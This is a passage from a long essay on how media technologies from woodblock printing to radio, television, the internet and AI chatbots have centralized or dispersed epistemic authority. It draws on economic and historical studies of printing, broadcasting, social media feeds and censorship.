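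In late 1939 the broadcasters' trade association adopted a code that kept controversial subjects out of paid programs. Many people thought it was aimed at Coughlin. Almost no station would sell him time after that, and he was off the air by the spring of 1940. Luther's enemies had never found a single decision that could silence him across Germany. Coughlin still had a weekly newspaper, which the government barred from the mail in 1942, after the United States entered the war.

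### Listeners and relief money

Gallup polls of Americans in the late 1930s, cited by Strömberg (1999) in *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending*, found that 70 percent depended on radio for their daily news and 88 percent thought its news commentators were truthful. In 1940, 52 percent named radio as their main source of news about the presidential campaign, compared with 38 percent for newspapers. Listeners also acted on what they heard. Pedemonte (2020), in *Fireside Chats*, found that spending on durable goods rose in cities where more people could hear Roosevelt's 1935 talk about his new social policies.

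But radio also gave many listeners more influence over politicians. Delivering newspapers to remote farms was expensive, and some farmers could not read. A politician who promised farmers like these a subsidy in the early 1920s might have won few votes, because many would not have heard about the promise or known whom to thank for the money. Once they owned radios, the same promise could win an election. Strömberg therefore expected governors to send more money to places with more radios.

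The Federal Emergency Relief Administration provided a good test. It spent $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935 and at its peak supported about 16 percent of Americans. Governors had a lot of say over which counties got the money. Radio ownership ranged from 63 percent of households in New Jersey to 5 percent in Mississippi. Strömberg compared counties within states, allowing for differences in income, unemployment, education and race. Each extra percentage point of households with a radio was associated with 0.62 percent more relief spending. A county one standard deviation higher in radio ownership got 11 percent more.

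Higher turnout explains little of this. One more percentage point of radio ownership raised turnout by about 0.11 percent, and each additional percent of turnout raised relief by 0.59 percent, so radio raised relief by less than 0.07 percent through turnout. The other 0.55 percent presumably reflects people who would have voted anyway but now knew what their governor had done for them. Each extra percentage point of illiteracy reduced spending by about 2 percent. The published version, *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (Strömberg 2004), also reports large effects of radio.

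Radios were not distributed at random, and a well-organized county might have had more of them and also been better at asking for relief. Wealth is a less likely explanation. Richer counties owned more radios but got less relief, so failing to account fully for wealth would make radio's effect look too small. If the result is right, a medium with very few speakers made politicians pay more attention to millions of farmers and poor readers, although those listeners had no more say than before over what was broadcast.

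### Three evening newscasts

Television reached its audience even faster than radio had. By 1960 it was in 87 percent of American homes, according to *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006). As it arrived in each market, people read fewer newspapers, listened to less radio and knew less about politics. Gentzkow estimates that television caused between a quarter and a half of the fall in turnout since the 1950s. The effect was largest in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered closely and television hardly mentioned.

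Scarce frequencies helped limit American television to three networks. Most early television sets could receive only twelve channels, and the government's 1952 plan left most cities with three or fewer stations on those channels. NBC, CBS and the American Broadcasting Company (ABC), which had begun as half of NBC's radio business, took nearly all of these stations. A fourth network, DuMont, could not find enough stations to carry its programs and had closed by 1956.

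In the mid-1960s, the three network newscasts drew 90 percent of the dinner-hour audience. If the networks had equal shares and many small programs split the rest, viewers had an effective number of sources of about 3.7. By the mid-1970s the networks' share had fallen to 75 percent, which gives 5.3 under the same assumptions. But if each pair of newscasts was 80 percent alike, three equal networks would count as only about 1.2 sources.

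They were probably very similar. With only three competitors, a network had little to gain by appealing to a minority. The historian Charles Ponce de Leon, whom Matthews quotes, describes an "overwhelming reliance" on official sources, such as politicians, diplomats and spokesmen for important organizations. Viewers got the impression that everyone who mattered held one of a narrow range of views. In 1961 CBS fired its correspondent Howard K. Smith for siding with the Freedom Riders, the activists challenging segregation on buses in Alabama. Within a few years, to Smith's annoyance, broadcasters could say the same things about civil disobedience without getting in trouble.

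Radio was less uniform because by then it relied less on the networks, and local stations needed programs. In the early 1960s, three right-wing broadcasters each appeared on more than a hundred local stations. A historian writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found with two co-authors that adding one of their programs raised the Republican vote by about 3 percent. He says a government campaign later in the decade forced many such programs off the air.

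Because the networks depended on the same officials, they could all make the same mistake, and viewers who switched channels would hear it again. On August 4, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson announced on television that North Vietnamese boats had again attacked American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. The networks and the major newspapers reported the attack as fact, and three days later Congress authorized Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia, with only two senators voting against. Historians now agree that the attack almost certainly never happened.

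## Internet publishing and the concentration of attention

An American who doubted the Gulf of Tonkin report in 1964 had few ways to find another account and almost no way to publish one. By the late 1990s anyone with a computer and a phone line could do both. In 1997 the US Supreme Court compared internet users to town criers whose voices carried much farther than any soapbox speaker's. Blogging software soon let people publish without knowing how to build a web page. Websites did not interfere with one another, so governments had no technical reason to ration them as they had rationed radio frequencies. Bloggers also did not have to cover years of losses while waiting for readers, as the owners of new daily papers did.

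Readers had no more time than before, however, and they now had to choose among millions of pages. Much of the argument about the internet's effect on epistemic authority is about how they chose.

### Benkler's blogs and Hindman's traffic

The law professor Yochai Benkler, in *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), argued that the web would give many more people a say than television had. One of his examples is Sinclair Broadcasting, whose 62 television stations reached a quarter of American households. Shortly before the 2004 presidential election, Sinclair told its stations to show a film attacking the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, and fired a reporter who objected. Nick Davis put up a website on a Monday to organize a boycott of the stations' advertisers, and by Friday it had 300,000 visitors. Sinclair eventually showed a different program with only parts of the film.

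Davis reached those people partly through a popular political blog, which had published a reader's suggestion for such a boycott. Benkler thought the web usually worked this way. People with a shared interest read each other's sites, and the best of what they found moved up to sites with larger audiences. Those sites had more influence, but there were so many routes between sites that no small group could control what got through.

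Benkler knew that attention was very uneven. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert had proposed that new links go mostly to sites that already have many. In their model, a site with 100 links gains ten new links for every one gained by a site with 10. Search engines strengthened the effect. Google relied heavily on counting links, so a site with many links appeared near the top of the results, where more people found it and some of them linked to it too. But other researchers found that older sites were not consistently ahead of newer ones, which suggests that a good new site could still rise quickly, as Google did despite starting years after Yahoo.

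The political scientist Matthew Hindman looked at which sites people visited. In a passage of his 2009 book quoted by Slee (2010), in *The Myth of Digital Democracy, by Matthew Hindman*, he reports that the top ten or twenty news outlets had a larger share of the audience online than in print. The smallest outlets had gained as well, and those in the middle had lost, especially local ones. Nielsen data for 2010 showed a similar imbalance. The top 7 percent of 4,600 news sites, or about 320, got 80 percent of the American traffic, according to Stray (2010), in *Internet as information democracy, or new media news monopolies?*

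Benkler and Hindman disagree most directly about small communities. Benkler cites studies in which links were spread more evenly within a narrow subject than across the whole web, so that many sites had a moderate readership. Hindman found that a few sites dominated at every level, even among sites about abortion law or Congress, as The New Atlantis (2009) recounts. If he is right, Benkler's first filter is less open than it looks. A critic writing for the law blog Balkinization (2009) accepted most of Hindman's findings but thought they showed only that the web was unequal. Benkler had already said that the fair comparison was with television, and 320 news sites is a large number by that standard.

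A more serious problem with Benkler's argument is that it describes a web of independent sites linking to one another, but within a few years of his book, many people were finding their news through a handful of companies that decided what to show them. Benkler had partly foreseen this danger when he warned that the owners of communications facilities could make some sites easier to reach and charge for doing so.

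### Search results and feeds

In *The Web unpacked*, Xavier (2024) estimated visits to websites worldwide in 2023. Visits fell about fifteenfold with each tenfold drop in rank, such as from the 1,000th site to the 10,000th. On his best estimate, 3,000 of the 354 million registered domains received half of all visits. His most cautious estimate is about 60,000, still a tiny fraction. Google had 79 percent of the traffic to search engines, and its largest competitor, the Chinese company Baidu, had less than 5 percent.

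A social media feed gives the company that runs it more control than a search engine does, because the user doesn't ask for anything in particular. The company typically predicts how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each available post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and puts the post with the highest total first. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 10. A careful post with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a comment scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. An insulting post with a 4 percent chance of a like and a 5 percent chance of a comment scores 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.54, so it goes first, although fewer people like it. If a comment were worth only 1 point, the careful post would score 0.11 and the insulting one 0.09, so the careful post would go first. By changing the weights, a platform can make this kind of choice for everyone who uses it, while a newspaper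 editor made it for one city.

Other platforms could offer a different ranking, but people join a social network because their friends are on it, so a better feed is rarely enough to make them leave. Large sites can also afford more engineers. According to an article in The Conversation, Hindman's later book, *The Internet Trap*, argues that big sites load faster, look better and update more often, so their users come back. Building and keeping a large audience remained expensive even after publishing became almost free, much as it had been for Victorian newspapers.

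### How 344,753 sites become about 18

In *How Americans Spend Their Time Online* (2026), Lazer, Ozturan and colleagues recorded the desktop browsing of 4,608 Americans between June 2024 and December 2025. The participants visited 344,753 sites. They spent 16.4 percent of their time on Gmail, 10.4 percent on YouTube and 8 percent on Facebook. The average participant spent more time on Gmail than on the 300,000 least-visited sites combined.

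Gmail adds 0.164², or 0.027, to the sum of squared shares, YouTube adds 0.011 and Facebook 0.006. The squares of the twelve largest shares, which the marketing publication PPC Land lists, add up to 0.051. No other site has more than 1.1 percent, so the rest together add at most 0.005. The effective number of sources is therefore 18 or 19. It falls to about 7 if we count owners instead of sites, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, has 35 percent of the time. Lazer does not expect this to change soon. "You get bigger by being big," he says in Northeastern University's *Gmail first, everything else later* (2026).

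These are shares of time, though, and email took up a quarter of it. Someone who believes an email from her sister is trusting her sister, whichever company delivers it. News sites took up only 2.5 percent of the time, slightly less than AI chatbots. The figures also leave out phones and work computers.

### Mobile internet and confidence in governments

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, tested whether the internet changed people's trust in their governments. They studied the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary browsing and video. They combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017, and compared how opinion changed in regions that gained coverage earlier and later.

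In the average region, 39 percent of the population gained access over the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. If the effect is proportional, going from no coverage to full coverage would lower confidence by about 6.4 points.

The drop in confidence probably did not come from mobile companies building first in places that were already turning against the government. Confidence had not been falling before 3G arrived, and the older 2G networks, which were useful for little besides texting, did not reduce it. Nor did 3G change confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without going online. The economists also got the same result when they predicted the spread of 3G from how often lightning struck each region, since lightning damages equipment and slows the building of networks.

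3G lowered confidence in the government only where the internet was uncensored, although it increased internet use in censored countries too. What people could read therefore mattered more than having a smartphone. The effect was larger where the government controlled newspapers and television, as we would expect if the internet supplied news that people could not get elsewhere. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark, 3G raised approval of the government.

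Governments probably deserved some of this loss of confidence, since real corruption scandals raised people's perception of corruption more in regions with 3G. Guriev and his co-authors could not measure how much false stories contributed, but they describe how supporters of Jair Bolsonaro spread such stories on WhatsApp during Brazil's 2018 election. The surveys also don't show whom people believed after losing confidence in the government.

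### China's controlled internet

In 2000 President Bill Clinton joked that controlling the internet in China would be like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. The Chinese government managed to control it through a few bottlenecks. Equipment on the country's international connections blocks foreign sites, including Facebook and Twitter since 2009. Inside the country, the government holds internet companies responsible for what their users post, so the companies use staff and software to delete banned material. This resembles the bargain with the Stationers' Company, whose members policed English printing to protect their own business. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010 and moved the service to Hong Kong, which left most of the market to Baidu. Even in 2006 Benkler promised only looser control in some dictatorships, conceding that China "seems to be doing too good a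 job" for him to promise more.

Ordinary Chinese users could still publish a great deal. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) compared posts on Chinese social media before and after censorship. They found that censors often left criticism of officials online but deleted posts that might bring people together in the street, including some that supported the government.

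Uneven attention probably makes censorship easier. On Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, the top 0.1 percent of videos get 58.8 percent of all views, according to *Shorter Is Different* (2024). A censor who could predict which videos would be popular could check one in a thousand and cover more than half of all views.

Blocking also works because many people do not try to get around it. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave students in Beijing free tools for reaching blocked sites. Access alone did not lead them to read politically sensitive news, because most did not know what it offered. When the researchers also encouraged some students to read it for a time, those students kept reading it afterward, and their views of the government changed substantially.

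### Did social media reveal opinions or distort them?

In countries without this kind of censorship, populist parties gained as the internet spread. Guriev and colleagues studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. In the average region, the growth of 3G reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. It raised the share of right-wing populists by 4.6 points and that of left-wing populists by 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing.

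Dan Williams, in an essay for Public Seminar (2025), attributes the rise of populism mainly to the loss of gatekeepers. Editors and broadcasters used to exclude views that educated elites rejected, some of them false or bigoted and others merely conservative. Once anyone could publish, writers and politicians found a large audience for those views, and people who held them discovered how many others shared them. Williams cites research that belief in conspiracy theories is no more common now than in the past, and points to a wide gap between voters and members of parliament on issues such as immigration and crime. In his view, ranking algorithms make popular content worse, but most of the demand was already there.

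The European results fit this explanation fairly well, since the parties that gained were the ones elites liked least. But left-wing populists also gained, which a gap over immigration does not explain, and governing parties lost votes even when they were populist. Anger at whoever is in power may explain as much of the results as the discovery of hidden opinions does.

The competing view is that social media misrepresents what people think. Another article in The Conversation calls it a "distorting prism", because people with radical opinions post more than moderates and ranking favors posts that provoke a reaction. Suppose 100 of a platform's 1,000 users are hostile partisans who each post five times a day, while the other 900 post once every five days. The partisans are a tenth of the users but write 500 of the 680 daily posts, or 74 percent. If ranking shows their posts twice as often,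 they make up 85 percent of what people see. In this example the algorithm is secondary, as Williams says. But even though every opinion in the feed is real, it is still a very poor guide to what the public believes.

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram mostly support Williams's view. Around the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, showed some users posts in chronological order for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but they became no less polarized. People who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks did not become less polarized either. In a 2018 experiment, however, people who left Facebook for four weeks became less polarized on political issues and knew less about the news.

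The experiments on Twitter, now X, found larger effects. The sociologist Chris Bail and his colleagues paid users to follow an account that reposted messages from the other side's politicians and commentators. After a month, Republicans had become more conservative. In 2023, another team compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. The ranked feed contained more angry and hostile political posts, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. This counts against the idea that ranking just gives people what they want, unless their clicks reflect their wishes better than their answers to researchers do.

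A third team, which included Zhuravskaya, assigned X users to a ranked or unranked feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved toward conservative positions on several issues, but people who switched away from it did not move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after the ranking stopped. That could also explain why the Meta experiment found so little, since its participants had used ranked feeds for years. All these experiments changed the feeds of only a few people at a time, so they would miss any effect ranking had already had on how politicians and newspapers wrote for everyone.

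### Publishing, distribution and belief

Almost anyone outside heavily censored countries can now publish, and most of what they publish has hardly any audience. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, drew a random sample of YouTube videos. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) gives some of the results. Only 13 percent of the videos had more than 1,000 views, and sixteen videos accounted for over half of all the views in the sample. The median video has 39 views, whereas YouTube tends to recommend videos with at least 10,000, as Ethan Zuckerman, one of the researchers, writes in *How big is YouTube?*

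Distribution became more concentrated in who controls it but less concentrated in which sites people visit. A few companies control search results and feeds, and can change them without anyone else's approval. But in British browsing data, direct visits to news sites were concentrated on a few well-known ones, while visits through search or social media were spread across more. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes search engines as having spread attention across many outside sites, which AI answers may not do.

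Hindman found that local news outlets received about one-sixth of news traffic and half of one percent of all traffic. Fortune (2025) reports that visits to the websites of the 100 largest American newspapers later fell by 45 percent in four years, partly because traffic was unusually high at the start of that period.

Trust is harder to measure than attention. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly fell from 72 percent in 1976 to 28 percent in 2025. It had already fallen to 53 percent in 1997, the year before Google was founded, so the internet can't have caused the whole decline. Former viewers of the network newscasts now divide their trust among many more people, including podcasters, activists and scientists with their own channels. This probably decentralized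 epistemic authority, even though most of those people depend on a few companies to reach their audience.

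## Whether the technology or the institutions decide

Radio began with much the same equipment in America, Britain and Germany but ended up under very different owners, which suggests that institutions matter more than technology. Yet broadcasting became concentrated in all three countries, which suggests that technology matters more. Scholars have proposed several general accounts of how media affect power, each of which is useful for forecasting only if some possible outcome would count against it.

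### Four accounts and what would count against them

Harold Innis, a Canadian economic historian, argued in *Empire and Communications* (1950) that stone, clay and parchment last a long time but are hard to move, so they suit priesthoods and traditions that endure for centuries. Papyrus and paper are light, so they help rulers send orders over long distances. He associated durable materials with decentralized, hierarchical institutions and light ones with centralized government.

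Innis's theory would be weakened if the same light material centralized authority in one place and divided it in another. Printed paper came close to doing both at once in sixteenth-century Germany. It helped divide a Church that had spanned western Europe, and it helped princes govern their own territories more closely. Innis linked print to both the Church's decline and the rise of nation-states, so both results fit his account. His distinction helps explain how far a message can travel and how long it lasts, but it explains little about how many people will send messages.

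Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, paid more attention to the law. Kirkus Reviews quotes the main claim of his *Technologies of Freedom* (1983), that "electronic technology is conducive to freedom". American law left print largely unregulated but required telephone companies to serve everyone and broadcasters to get licenses. Pool expected computers to merge these media. In a passage quoted by Brookings, he feared that officials would then apply broadcasting's "unfree tradition of law" to all of them. He called himself a "soft" determinist, according to SCL's *Iron Laws of Cyberspace*. He thought technology pushed toward freedom but bad rules could stop it.

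Two developments challenge Pool's view. China's government has kept control of the internet, a medium with plenty of channels, and in the United States a few companies have gained control of search results and feeds. Pool could attribute the first to bad law, but the second is harder for him to explain, because the courts gave the internet much the same protection as print. His account works best for radio, where scarce frequencies gave officials a reason to choose the speakers.

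The law professor Tim Wu centers *The Master Switch* (2010) on such companies. He describes a "Cycle" in which an open industry becomes closed, until a newer technology or the government breaks it up. The American Prospect (2011) discusses a related argument by Jonathan Zittrain, another law professor, that users help to close open systems. Anyone can write a program, including a virus, for a personal computer, so people move to safer devices that one company controls, such as the iPhone.

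American radio fits Wu's Cycle closely. But British radio had hardly any open phase, American television began with a few networks and opened up later, and nobody ever monopolized printing across the German-speaking lands. Wu drew his main examples from the American telephone, film, radio and television industries. The Cycle also has no timetable, so its defenders can always say that an open medium has not closed yet.

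Other scholars think existing courts, churches, guilds and markets determine a medium's effects. If these institutions alone determined them, places with the same institutions would turn out the same with or without a new medium, and countries with different institutions would get different results from it. Rubin's finding that early presses helped the Reformation counts against the first prediction, and the concentration of radio in three very different countries counts against the second. Both cases fit a weaker version of the view, in which a technology creates certain bottlenecks and institutions decide who controls them.

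### Whether print made texts reliable

Each of these accounts has to separate what a technology does by itself from what people do with it, and historians of print disagree about how to do so. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that printing stabilized texts. Each scribe who copies a text adds new mistakes to the old ones. A printer can give hundreds of astronomers the same table of star positions and use any corrections they send in to improve the next edition. In an early article, Eisenstein described her speculations as "possibly unfounded and certainly still shaky". Her 1979 book, *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*, defended them at length and became very influential.

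Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were often no more reliable than manuscripts. Other publishers quickly and sloppily copied Galileo's pictures of the moon. The printers of Shakespeare's First Folio (1623) corrected pages while the press was running and bound corrected and uncorrected sheets together, so copies differ. A reader in seventeenth-century London needed to know who had printed a book and who was selling it before she could trust it.

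Johns argues that people made print trustworthy over time. The Stationers punished members who pirated each other's books, booksellers protected their reputations, and the Royal Society, England's scientific academy, supervised its own printers. In an extract on Whiki's *Johns 1998*, he says that print "seems to be self-explanatory" and recommends studying periods when people still disagreed about what now seems essential to it. In a journal debate, Eisenstein (2002) defended her thesis in *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited*. Johns (2002), in *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*, attributed print's power to communities of people rather than to print itself.

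Johns's examples are less damaging if we compare print with handwriting rather than with modern publishing. Even a bad edition of Galileo gave hundreds of readers nearly the same bad diagram, so a critic could tell them all which page was wrong. Peter Stallybrass, a scholar of early books, admits that Eisenstein's thesis has problems but considers its main argument "even stronger than she originally proposed". Nir Shafir, in *The Order and Disorder of Communication*, is much more cautious and thinks historians can firmly attribute to the press only its ability to produce millions of books.

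Suppose two countries import the same presses, but only one has booksellers with reputations to protect and courts that punish forgery. If Eisenstein is right, both should get more reliable books fairly soon. If Johns is right, the country without these safeguards may just get more copies of everything, including forgeries. A historian who studied only the country with them could easily mistake the effect of its booksellers and courts for an inherent effect of the press.

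### The Chinese examinations and the Korean royal foundry

Printers in China were using woodblocks by the eighth century. A carver pasted a handwritten page face down on a block of wood and cut away everything except the strokes. A printer then inked the block and rubbed paper over it. The publisher needed no press or type, and could store the blocks and print twenty more copies years later. A European printer had to buy type and guess how many copies would sell.

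The Chinese government printed the Confucian classics between 932 and 953, and by 1600 commercial publishers were selling novels, almanacs and medical handbooks. Low printing costs were not enough to decentralize authority and fill China with rival doctrines, partly because many buyers of serious books were preparing for the civil service examinations. The historian John Chaffee estimates that the number of candidates in the first round rose from 20,000 or 30,000 in the early eleventh century to perhaps 400,000 by the mid-thirteenth. From the early fourteenth century until 1905, with some interruptions, examiners expected candidates to follow the philosopher Zhu Xi's interpretation of the classics.

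A candidate for a government post therefore had little reason to study a rival interpretation, and publishers competed to sell the same texts and model essays. Even a hundred such publishers might count as little more than one independent source. Still, the examinations did not control everything people read. Publishers kept selling the banned books of Li Zhi, who mocked orthodox Confucians, after he died in prison in 1602. In the 1770s and 1780s the Qianlong emperor's officials destroyed roughly 3,000 titles, which suggests that the syllabus alone had not kept readers orthodox.

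Koreans were printing with metal type by 1377, almost eighty years before Gutenberg finished his Bible. In 1403 King Taejong set up a royal foundry. It mostly served the government, which printed small editions of approved works for officials and schools. In 1577 some people in Seoul began using movable type to print and sell a version of the court's news bulletin. King Seonjo shut down their version within months and punished them.

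In Germany, by contrast, profit-seeking firms owned the type. Type was also more expensive in Korea, because scholars there wrote in Chinese characters and a set could run to 100,000 pieces or more, which few private printers could have afforded. King Sejong introduced a Korean alphabet of 28 letters in the 1440s, which could have made printing much cheaper, but officials went on using Chinese characters for serious works. The preferences of the court and scholars therefore helped keep private printing expensive.

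### Why the Ottomans printed so late

Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal opened a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians followed in the 1560s. Both groups printed in their own alphabets. The first officially approved press for Turkish, which used Arabic script, came only after 1727, when the sultan gave permission to İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam.

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) attributes the Ottoman delay in adopting mass printing to the sultans' need for religious legitimacy. The sultan appointed the chief jurist, and religious scholars encouraged people to accept his rule and pay his taxes. When asked whether the tithe had to be a tenth, one sixteenth-century chief jurist answered that it could be as much as half. The scholars' influence depended on teaching in person. A student earned the right to pass on a text by reading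 it aloud to a teacher and showing that he understood it. Printed books would have weakened that influence by letting people learn without a teacher.

The three economists express the sultan's choice as a formula for his revenue:

R = β₀S₀ × θ × e^(γθ)

Here S₀ is the surplus that society produces without printing, and β₀ sets the share of it that the ruler can collect. θ is the most productive use of printing he allows, and it equals 1 if he allows none. γ is the effect of printing on his legitimacy, and it is negative if printing makes people less willing to pay. Suppose free printing would double the surplus, so that θ could rise to 2. If γ is −0.4, free printing raises his revenue by 34 percent, so he allows it. If γ is −0.8, free printing would reduce his revenue by 10 percent, and he does best by restricting printing to θ = 1.25, which raises it by 2 percent. If γ is −1.2, any printing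 would reduce his revenue, and free printing would reduce it by 40 percent, so he bans it.

Coşgel and his co-authors think the Ottomans were in the last of these positions. European rulers could allow printing and regulate it, because they already depended less on the Church, and universities had broken the Church's monopoly on producing books. By the eighteenth century the Ottoman religious elite had lost much of its reputation, and the sultans relied more on provincial notables, so printing threatened the sultans less. Coşgel and his co-authors don't attribute the delay to a general dislike of new technology, since the Ottomans adopted firearms within decades. The comparison helps their case, but firearms were more urgent than printing because an army that adopted them late could lose a war.

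It is doubtful that any Ottoman sultan banned printing. Many histories say that Bayezid II did so in 1485, and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515 on pain of death. Kathryn Schwartz looked for evidence and concluded that the surviving sources do not support the story, a conclusion reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023). Blair (2023), in *Contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*, explains that Schwartz traced the story to a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, an unreliable traveler who cited no evidence. She found only two real decrees about printing, one from 1588 that protected European merchants who sold Arabic books and one from 1727 that authorized Müteferrika's press.

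Coşgel and colleagues concede that the edict is poorly documented but argue that some severe restriction existed. According to the 1727 permission, printing will be "unveiled like a bride", which sounds like the end of a prohibition. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, also finds no archival evidence for the edict, but he cites two European travelers who reported that Jewish printers could not use Arabic type. In 1634 a Jewish book collector wrote that he would have to print Arabic in Hebrew letters "because the Turks do not want it". So there may have been an informal restriction, or one specifically on non-Muslim printers.

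Demand for printed books may also have been low. A seventeenth-century French scholar saw an Istanbul bookseller struggle to sell a handsome printed edition of Avicenna's medical *Canon*, although handwritten copies cost much more. The Medici press in Rome, which had printed the edition in 1593, still had 810 unsold copies in the eighteenth century. European editions in Arabic were often full of mistakes, which probably put buyers off. Müteferrika himself blamed a shortage of people who knew how to print, and others blamed concern for the scribes' livelihoods.

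If a ban had been holding back strong demand, we would expect a rush of books after 1727. Instead, the approved presses published only 33 by the end of the century. This counts against the economists' theory but does not refute it, because the permission covered only selected printers and excluded religious books, which might have sold best. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, adds that religious scholars checked Müteferrika's texts and later ran presses themselves. This suggests the clergy were not united against printing, although all her evidence comes from after 1727, when the economists think the danger had already faded. The economists' theory is coherent, but there is little direct evidence that any sultan reasoned this way.

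The Ottomans also had a pamphlet war without print. Shafir describes how short, cheap, handwritten texts spread arguments about tobacco and prayer at saints' graves across the empire in the seventeenth century. ʿAbd al-Ghanī al-Nābulusī of Damascus wrote at least 280 works. His most popular pamphlet was about whether fluid from a common medical treatment, putting a chickpea in a wound, invalidated a Muslim's prayers. Shafir argues that pamphlets polarized readers, encouraged false claims of authorship and brought poorly educated people into public debate, effects that historians of Europe often credit to the press. Handwritten pamphlets did not lead to an Ottoman Reformation, but people could evidently challenge one another's religious authority without a press.

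### Nine cases side by side

The table summarizes these cases, along with those from earlier centuries and from the decades of broadcasting and the internet. The last two columns describe the effect on the number of independent sources and involve a good deal of judgment.

| Medium | Entry cost | Main bottleneck | First effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodblock print, China | Low | Examination syllabus | Centralized | Mixed by 1600 |
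| Metal type, Korea | High | Royal foundry | Centralized | Still centralized in 1600 |
| Movable type, German lands | Moderate | None across the region | Decentralized by 1530 | Regional monopolies by 1600 |
| Arabic-script type, Ottoman Empire | High | Permission and skilled printers | Little change by 1800 | More books after 1830, effect unclear |
| Newspapers, Britain | Low, then high | Advertising | Decentralized in the 1830s | Centralized by 1910 |
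| Radio, United States | Low, then high | Licenses and networks | Decentralized in 1922 | Centralized by 1938 |
| Radio, Britain and Germany | Low for equipment, but closed by law | State license | Centralized | Still centralized in 1938 |
| Television, United States | High | Three networks | Centralized | Decentralized by 2000, after cable |
| Internet, uncensored countries | Very low | Search engines and feeds | Decentralized | Mixed today |

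In four of the five cases where entry was fairly cheap and the authorities did not prevent it, the technology first decentralized epistemic authority. China is the exception. In the other four, someone later gained control of a bottleneck, though the internet's later effect is mixed. That partly supports Wu, but American television moved in the opposite direction. Entry cost depends on more than technology. A small transmitter cost about as much in London as in Pittsburgh, but a Londoner could not get a license to broadcast with it.

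The bottleneck seems to explain the later effects better than entry cost does. Shafir similarly argues that new technologies matter less for how much information they spread than for the "new material chokepoints and bottlenecks" they create. But the decisive bottleneck is much easier to identify in hindsight. Few people in 1855 would have expected advertising to be the main threat to radical newspapers.

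### Limits of the comparison

Nine cases are too few to separate the possible causes. Even if entry cost, literacy, political division and the legal system each had only two possible values, they would form sixteen combinations, at least seven of which would have no example. The cases also influenced one another. The BBC, for example, was partly a response to America's crowded airwaves. And several causes often worked together, as they did in Luther's success.

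The choice of dates can reverse a result. German printers mostly helped the Church in 1480 and helped divide it in 1530, but by 1600 many families again heard one official doctrine. American television looks centralizing in 1965 and decentralizing in 2000. Moving the first effect of German printing back to 1480 would reduce the count from four cases out of five to three.

Historians also tend to study media that seem to have changed the world. Shafir complains that they have long favored stories of technological revolution, and Schwartz objects that asking why the Ottomans took so long to print treats Europe's experience as normal. Less successful media rarely appear in historians' comparisons. Pool's predictions covered videotex, an early system for sending pages of text to home screens, which never caught on in the United States. Citizens band radio let millions of Americans broadcast cheaply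 to their neighbors in the 1970s, but most of them later lost interest. A table that included many such media would probably show that cheap, open technologies often have little effect on whom people believe.

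## The forecast that AI will centralize authority

Writers who expect AI to centralize epistemic authority often compare it with the three American television networks of the 1960s. They argue that a few companies train the leading language models on much the same text, with heavy weight on newspapers, encyclopedias and academic journals, and then train them further to give accurate, mainstream answers. People who used to compare several sources accept one such answer instead, so their beliefs become more alike. The argument can fail at any step. For instance, three companies could sell nearly identical models without making beliefs more alike, if their customers rarely change their minds.

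### Three forecasts, and a fourth

Three essays from early 2026 make versions of this argument, but they predict different things.

Matthews predicts that chatbots will make people's beliefs about the facts converge. A social media feed selects different material for each user, whereas a chatbot behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it context. His main example is the death of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in Minneapolis in January 2026. Elon Musk claimed that Good had tried to run people over. Users of X then asked Grok, the chatbot built by Musk's company, and it answered that the evidence did not show this. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. His forecast would be wrong if people who relied on chatbots came to disagree more about the facts.

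In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, Dan Williams predicts that AI will increase deference to experts. He thinks chatbots have an advantage over human experts because they can answer each person's particular doubts at any length, and do so politely, so nobody loses face by changing their mind. If chatbots led people to agree on something that most experts reject, opinion would still converge, but his forecast would be wrong. *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage*, a summary of the essay on the Ukrainian site Hvylya, quotes him calling the thesis "highly speculative" and saying that it rests mainly on his own use of chatbots.

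The essay in The Argument is mostly about production. The internet made information cheap to produce, but only the largest companies and governments can afford to train a leading AI model. The essay considers the objection that billions of people will use these few models for opposite purposes. It replies that a handful of institutions controlled the printing press even though it also produced conflicting texts. That is an odd precedent, because conflicting texts divided the Church's authority in the German lands. A company that made every typewriter in the world would also have centralized production, without deciding what anyone typed. The production claim therefore matters mainly if the companies' models also shape the answers people get.

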